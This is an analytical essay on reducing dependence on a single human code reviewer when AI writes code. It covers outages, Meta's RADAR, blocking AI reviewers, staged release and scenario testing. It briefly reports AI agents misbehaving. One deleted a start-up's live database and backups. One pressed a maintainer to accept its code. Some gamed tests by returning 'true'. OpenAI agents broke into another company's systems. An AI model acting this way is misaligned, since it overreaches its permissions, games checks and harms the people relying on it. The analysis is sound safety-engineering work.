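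In a later report, Microsoft traced the outage to a change it had enabled in July on the gateway servers that handle incoming connections, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Under certain loads, parts of a program on these servers competed for the same resource until the servers ran out of processing power and memory.

The change had gone through Microsoft's normal staged deployment. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explains that it spread worldwide over several weeks and then ran for more than three months without causing trouble. Load tests had missed the fault because they tended to use machines with fewer processor cores, where it was less severe.

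Several ordinary events then coincided. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the gateway servers that also carried email. Nearly 14% of those servers' capacity was out of service for other reasons, and North American demand was at its daily peak. When some servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the rest, which then failed too. Reason's Swiss cheese model describes this kind of coincidence.

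Reverting the July change wasn't enough to fix the problem, so engineers had to disconnect servers in batches, install a repair and restart them. The Korea Times' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) describes a memo in which an executive wrote that top engineers had exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats and still struggled to form a common picture, because the diagnostic data was scattered across systems. A shortage of experts therefore doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

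Woodruff treats the July change as human-written code that competent people had reviewed properly. That's a reasonable guess, but Microsoft hasn't said publicly who wrote or reviewed it. Its denial concerns the cause of the outage, not whether an AI tool helped write the change. If the usual review took place, the reviewer would have had to foresee how the change would behave on powerful machines under a combination of loads that didn't occur for months.

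The outage is a useful comparison for failures involving AI because it shows that a serious fault can get through review, testing and a staged release at a large, experienced company even when no AI involvement is reported. When a fault gets through elsewhere, that alone isn't evidence that AI or an overloaded reviewer was to blame.

### How many cases fit the pattern

| Case | Role of AI | Human checks before the harm | What failed | What stopped the harm |
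|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code memory bug (2026) | AI reviewed the change; Anthropic hasn't said whether AI wrote it | Several reviews, exact number unpublished | Reviews and tests all missed the bug | Users' reports led to a fix after 15 days |
| Heartbleed (2011–2014) | None | One reviewer | Author and reviewer both overlooked a missing length check | A Google researcher reported the flaw and OpenSSL repaired it |
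| XZ Utils (2024) | None reported | None that the attacker needed to pass for a release | An overstretched maintainer had shared control with the attacker | An outside engineer investigated slow logins |
| AISI test (2026) | An agent submitted the code and pressed the maintainer | At least one maintainer | AISI's controls on its own agent | The maintainer refused the code |
| Knight Capital (2012) | None reported | None on the deployment | A technician missed one of eight servers | Knight stopped sending orders after about 45 minutes |
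| Amazon Q extension (2025) | The target was an AI product; AWS reported no AI role in the attack | None reported | A token had excessive permissions | A syntax error kept the code from running |
| Start-up's database (April 2026) | An agent deleted it directly | None reported | The agent had the power to delete live data and backups | Nothing reported; the deletion was over in nine seconds |
| Microsoft 365 (2026) | None, by Microsoft's account | Unpublished | Testing and staged release missed a dormant fault | Engineers installed a repair and restarted servers in batches |

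None of these eight cases, nor any of Amazon's outages, shows one overloaded senior reviewer approving faulty AI-written code. Heartbleed's review is the closest match, with one reviewer in an understaffed project, but a person wrote the code. A model may have written the Claude Code bug, but more than one review missed it. Woodruff, who believes that unreviewed AI code is a growing danger, concedes that critics can fairly say he can't point to an outage caused by AI-written code.

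The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. To recognise one, an outsider would need to know whether AI wrote the change, who approved it and how much else that person had to review. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft has published any of these facts about its failure. Both companies sell AI coding tools, so they have little reason to volunteer that AI wrote a faulty change.

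The cases also distort the picture of how well reviewers perform, because organisations publish serious failures and rarely publish the changes a reviewer stopped. A stopped change makes the news only when something else about it is unusual. Suppose again that a reviewer reads 1,000 changes, 20 of them defective, and stops 12. If one of the eight that escape causes an outage big enough to make the news, the public learns about one miss and none of the 12 catches. A better reviewer who stopped 18 would miss only two, and such outages would happen about a quarter as often, but outsiders could measure that improvement only if they knew how many changes the company had made.

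An incident rate avoids part of this problem because it includes the changes that caused no trouble. Woodruff cites figures from Faros AI in which production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% on teams that used AI heavily. The figure comes from a vendor and doesn't show whether a tired reviewer, a careful one or nobody had read the changes that failed.

News coverage also favours some kinds of failure. A day-long email outage makes headlines around the world, while a gift-card discount that costs a shop money for three months may never be noticed outside its accounts department. A mistake by an AI agent will probably also attract more attention than the same mistake by an engineer.

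The number of known faults depends on how hard engineers look for them. According to Walden, OpenSSL had 66 reported vulnerabilities in the roughly 16 years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it, even though the quality of its code improved greatly. Developers were also changing the code much more often by then, so some of the 110 may have been newly introduced. But Walden concludes that a project with few known vulnerabilities may simply be putting little effort into finding them.

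## Ways to depend less on one reviewer

A final reviewer with forty requests waiting would probably catch more defects if she had to review only twenty. But a person or tool must then choose which requests to keep from her, and a wrong choice lets a dangerous change merge without anyone reading it.

### Merging low-risk changes without a person

Meta makes this choice with a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). Adams and colleagues describe a series of checks, and a change that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer.

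1. RADAR first works out who or what wrote the change. If a fixed script makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, people can approve the script once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI review. If a language model writes each edit, every change must pass separately.
2. Next it checks eligibility. RACER, Meta's coding agent, works from saved prompts for particular jobs, such as removing unused code. A prompt qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. An engineer must belong to a group that takes turns responding when a service breaks. Open-source code and code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting, always go to a person.
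3. A risk model ranks the change by how likely it is to cause a production incident. Changes from RACER's most trusted prompts must be among the safest 50%, and those from other AI tools among the safest 20%. For engineers' own changes, the default is the safest 5%.
4. An AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each edit into safe categories, such as added logging, or risky ones, such as a possible logic error. It accepts the change only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least eight out of ten.
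5. Automated tests and other fixed checks must give acceptable results.
6. A tool's change then merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. An engineer can merge at once and get a human review afterwards, or none at all if the change also meets stricter criteria.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

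These rates don't show that RADAR reviews better than people, because it accepts only changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then include the remaining 40% of those that cause incidents, so its incident rate would be about one-thirteenth that of the flagged group, even before any review. Selecting only the safest part of that 90%, and then only edits such as tidying and logging, could lower the ratio to one-fiftieth.

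The rates are also per change reviewed, and RADAR didn't merge 38% of those changes. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes it merged, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. That would still be about half the revert rate of other changes and one-thirtieth of their incident rate. A fair test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers as well and compare what later went wrong in each half.

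Meta also relaxed the risk threshold, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and concluded that safety hadn't suffered. It reports that RADAR approved 60% of eligible changes afterwards, but doesn't give the earlier figure. The revert and incident rates cover all 535,000 changes, so they can't show whether the newly eligible ones were riskier.

According to the paper, RADAR cut the median time from opening a change to closing it by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The paper doesn't give the two medians. If human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, the real reduction was about 77%. If they took 3.3 times as long, it was about 70%. The paper also reports a 35% fall in the median time changes spent waiting for or undergoing review. But simple changes would probably have closed sooner than difficult ones under any system.

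RADAR probably reduces the average reviewer's load more than the expert's. Of the fifteen changes that Priya, the hypothetical shop's payments expert, reviews each week, nine touch payments. If a similar system handled half of the other six, her load would fall by only a fifth. It might handle some payments changes too, but those would be the ones that least needed her knowledge.

The risk model can also become a single point of failure. It learns from recorded incidents, so a gift-card discount that lost money unnoticed for months might count as a success in its training data. The AI reviewer is supposed to catch what the model misses, but one part of Meta has in effect switched off the risk threshold for changes from automated tools and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

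### AI reviewers that can block a merge

An AI reviewer can also work alongside the human one and block changes that the human would have approved. Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026) reports that OpenAI now puts every engineer's pull request through an AI security review that can block the merge without human involvement. The piece is a short summary of another outlet's article, and it repeats a claim that OpenAI's review models are "superhuman" without giving any results.

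*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI engineers, gives a fuller account of an earlier version. It says that an AI reviewer checked every pull request at the company, but doesn't mention any power to block them. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, says its own system can block changes. Several specialised AI reviewers examine each change, and a coordinating agent merges their findings, judges how serious they are and blocks the change if it finds a severe problem. Cloudflare says the system has handled tens of thousands of changes with "impressive accuracy".

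The main objection to blocking is the false alarm. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which tested five models, found that they can report errors in correct code, and that more detailed instructions may make this worse. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that their reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, since engineers ignore a noisy tool. They wanted it to report findings that maximise:

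P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct finding saves two hours, checking it takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. A comment is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If the tool can block the merge, a false alarm could delay an urgent repair. If that wastes three hours instead of twenty minutes, blocking is worthwhile only if the finding has at least a 63% chance of being right. An AI reviewer should therefore comment on many problems without being sure enough of them to block the merge.

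Someone also has to be able to overrule a mistaken block. If only the head of security can, every disputed change waits for one person, but if any author can, authors in a hurry will learn to click past the warning.

An AI reviewer that can read the whole codebase and run the program could find some defects that a second person reading the same pull request would not see there. OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had this access. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start treating a clean AI review as a guarantee of safety.

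### Whether the reviewing model shares the author's blind spots

At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code, so the reviewer might overlook the mistakes it tends to make as an author. Trębacz and colleagues tested this on bugs that engineers had already confirmed. The reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in code by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its performance also fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computing time.

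Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring and consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But this measures only whether the comments it made were useful, and leaves out any problems it missed because of a blind spot.

The test on known bugs has the same weakness. Its bugs came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, which people then checked. A defect that both generations of the model overlook couldn't have been in the test, so even a perfect score wouldn't have ruled out shared blind spots.

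Using another company's model as the reviewer should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the wrong ones were equally tempting, they would match by chance 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the benefit of a second company's model may shrink as models improve. But these were mostly multiple-choice tests, and the results may not apply equally to code because there are many more ways to get a program wrong.

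Starting a new session for the review is an easier precaution. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) gave a model only the finished work, without the conversation that produced it. The model reviewed better this way than it did with repeated reviews in the original conversation, where a second pass showed no clear gain over the first. So some of the problem seems to come from seeing the reasoning behind a mistake rather than from the model itself. A new session can't give the model knowledge it never had, such as which of a shop's two refund calculations is out of date.

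When the AI reviewer also rewrites code, a count of the bugs it finds can be misleading. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) looks at Claude and Codex reviewing each other's work. It instead measures whether the final program is more correct than the draft, and counts repairs and new faults separately. If a reviewer repairs 10 of 20 faulty programs but breaks 4 of 80 sound ones, it leaves 14 faulty programs, not the 10 that a count of repairs alone would suggest.

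### Asking more of authors

Companies can also make authors check more of their own work before they request a review. *The defender’s window is closing* describes how OpenAI does this for security flaws. Agents try to reproduce each suspected flaw in a running copy of the system, then prepare a repair and test it. The reviewer receives the repair along with the evidence. Agents reproduced 19.5% of the suspected flaws, and 37% were duplicates. A person who read every report as it came in would have spent much of her time on duplicates and on flaws that the agents could not reproduce.

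Ordinary pull requests could meet a similar standard. Whoever submits the gift-card discount could show a test purchase that gave the wrong total before the change and gives the right one after it. One objection is that an agent can produce convincing evidence as easily as code. McCarthy (2026) recalls in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that agents passed narrow tests by writing code that just returned "true". A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code is less likely to be accidentally misleading, but it checks only the case its author thought of. If neither the engineer nor the agent thinks of gift cards, the evidence will look complete even though no test covers them.

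Smaller changes are easier to understand, and an agent can easily split a large one. But arbitrary splits would make review worse, because a bug may lie in how the pieces fit together. Each piece has to make sense and work on its own. For example, one could calculate a discount and another could display it.

A limit on open pull requests caps the review queue. Suppose ten authors send a total of twelve changes a day to a reviewer who can read ten. Her backlog grows by two a day, and after thirty working days a new request waits six days. If each author may have only two requests open at once, the backlog can't exceed twenty and no request waits longer than about two days. The reviewer still reads ten changes a day, but authors have to stop and wait sooner, before they have written another forty changes that nobody has time to read.

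Authors will object that a limit on review requests wastes the speed they gained from AI, and some will pack more into each request to get around it. While they wait, authors could test their own work or learn to review each other's, and a limit on the size of each request would discourage packing. RADAR limits each of RACER's prompts to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day. A limit of 2,000 can't do much to protect a human reviewer's attention, although most of those changes may never need human review.

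Experts can also get involved before anyone writes the code. In the Four Signals summary, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux argues that people should spend less time reviewing code and more time discussing its purpose and design beforehand. A ten-minute discussion with Priya before the agent starts may prevent a gift-card fault that she could easily miss in a finished change. This makes better use of her time, but the team still depends on her as its only payments expert.

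### Limiting the damage after approval

Staged release and automatic rollback reduce the harm from a bad approval. Software compares customers on the new version with those still on the old one. If errors on the new version exceed a set limit, the software restores the old version without waiting for an engineer. Once trading had begun at Knight Capital, an automatic stop would have helped far more than a second review.

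A smaller first stage limits the damage from severe faults but delays the detection of mild ones. Suppose a shop takes 10,000 orders a day, 1% of which normally fail at checkout, and a faulty change raises this to 2%. After 900 orders on the new version, the team should expect 18 failures instead of nine, which is about the smallest gap it could confidently distinguish from chance. Reaching 900 orders takes nine days if 1% of customers get the new version, and less than a day if 10% do. In both cases about nine extra orders fail before the team notices, so for mild faults a tiny first stage mainly adds delay. If a severe fault makes every checkout fail and the team takes an hour to respond, a 1% stage loses about four orders, while a full release loses more than 400.

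This protection would catch the double gift-card discount only if the team had thought in advance to track the average discount for each payment method. Other faults appear too late, as Microsoft's did before the November email outage.

There is little published evidence on how much harm these methods prevent. OpenAI says it had to roll back only 0.53% of the security repairs that its agents wrote, but people had reviewed the consequential ones, and a repair that introduced a fault nobody noticed would also count as a success. OpenAI also found a gap between the repairs it had merged and those running across its systems. A reviewer can approve a good repair that never reaches some of the machines that need it, just as the technician at Knight missed the eighth server.

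Rolling back a program doesn't restore a database that it has deleted. Preventing such harm requires narrow permissions, which give each person or agent only the access needed for a job. OpenAI says it expanded how much work its agents could do separately from what they could change, so an agent could investigate a live system without being able to alter it. Brockman, OpenAI's president, also recommends narrow permissions in *The Defender's Window*, which he wrote after the company's own agents had broken into another company's live systems, partly by using login details that had leaked onto the internet. That attack involved nothing for a code reviewer to approve or refuse.

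Engineers complain, often rightly, that narrow permissions slow them down. A common compromise is to grant extra access for one task and withdraw it automatically afterwards. But the person who grants that access may end up approving requests as hurriedly as an overloaded code reviewer.

### Removing human review

StrongDM, which makes security software, has gone furthest in reducing its dependence on human reviewers. Its rules forbid engineers on its AI team from writing or reviewing code, whereas OWASP and Debian want a person to understand AI-written code before it is added to a codebase. StrongDM's engineers instead specify what the software should do and correct the system that builds it. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025.

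Agents could game ordinary tests, so the team wrote "scenarios" that describe what a user tries to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judges how each attempt turns out. The team's main measure, "satisfaction", is the share of attempts that would probably satisfy the user. The team also built working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

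The best argument for StrongDM's approach is that scenarios test what the program does when it runs, while a person reading the code has to imagine it. Thousands of runs can cover combinations that no reviewer would have time to work through, and every run gets the same check. If reviewers are already approving code without reading it, as some company records suggest, replacing their review with scenarios might well make the software safer.

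But scenarios cover only what their writers thought to include. If a shop runs 3,000 simulated purchases without a failure, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 similar purchases would fail. If none of the simulated purchases uses a gift card, the shop learns nothing about whether gift cards work. A simulated outside service can also be wrong in the same way as the code that depends on it. Security flaws are particularly difficult to catch because software can completely satisfy ordinary users and still let a stranger in. StrongDM could write scenarios for attackers too, but it would have to anticipate the attack.

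Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) also argues that the approach inverts how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. StrongDM arguably remains responsible for its product, and customers can sue it, whether or not an employee read the code, just as a carmaker is responsible for a part that a robot welded. But that responsibility doesn't give the company anyone who understands the code when it breaks.

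McCarthy's account shows that a team can build software this way, but it gives no defect or incident rates, so readers can't tell from it how safe the software is. Willison (2026), a programmer who had seen a demonstration, compares the approach to a "dark factory", where the machines need no light because nobody is there to look. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use, or about $250,000 over 250 working days. For a small company, that may cost more than hiring a second expert.

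### Which failures each arrangement addresses

| Arrangement | Reviewer misses a defect | Reviewer is overloaded or away | Someone pressures, deceives or bypasses her | New single point of failure it can create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based routing | Indirectly, by leaving her more time for risky changes | Yes, for low-risk changes | No; an author may reword or split a change to lower its score | The risk model |
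| AI reviewer that can block | Yes, unless it has the same blind spot | Partly; it still checks hurried approvals, but its findings take time to judge | Partly, if nobody can merge around it | The reviewing model, or the person who can overrule it |
| Requirements on authors | Partly, by removing some defects first | Yes, especially limits on open requests | Little; authors can supply misleading evidence | The author's own idea of what needs testing |
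| Staged release and rollback | Yes, if the fault affects something the team measures | Partly; it catches some hurried approvals | Partly, if every change must go through it | The monitoring, or the system that deploys and reverts changes |
| Narrow permissions | Partly, by limiting what faulty code can reach | No | Yes, for actions outside the permissions | The person or system that grants access |
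| Scenarios instead of human review | Yes, if a scenario covers the fault | Yes | Partly; there is no reviewer to pressure, but someone could weaken the scenarios | The judging model, or whoever writes the scenarios |

Several of these arrangements also depend on someone anticipating the same problem. An author's test, a monitoring chart and a scenario would each have caught the double gift-card discount if somebody had thought of gift cards. If Priya is the only person who would think of them, a team that adds all three without asking her can still miss the fault.

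The table treats each arrangement separately, but a company may use one AI model in several of them. Brockman says OpenAI designs its systems so that several independent controls would have to fail at once to cause a catastrophe. If the same model writes the discount, reviews it, writes the tests and judges the scenarios, one misreading of how gift cards work could go undetected through all four steps.
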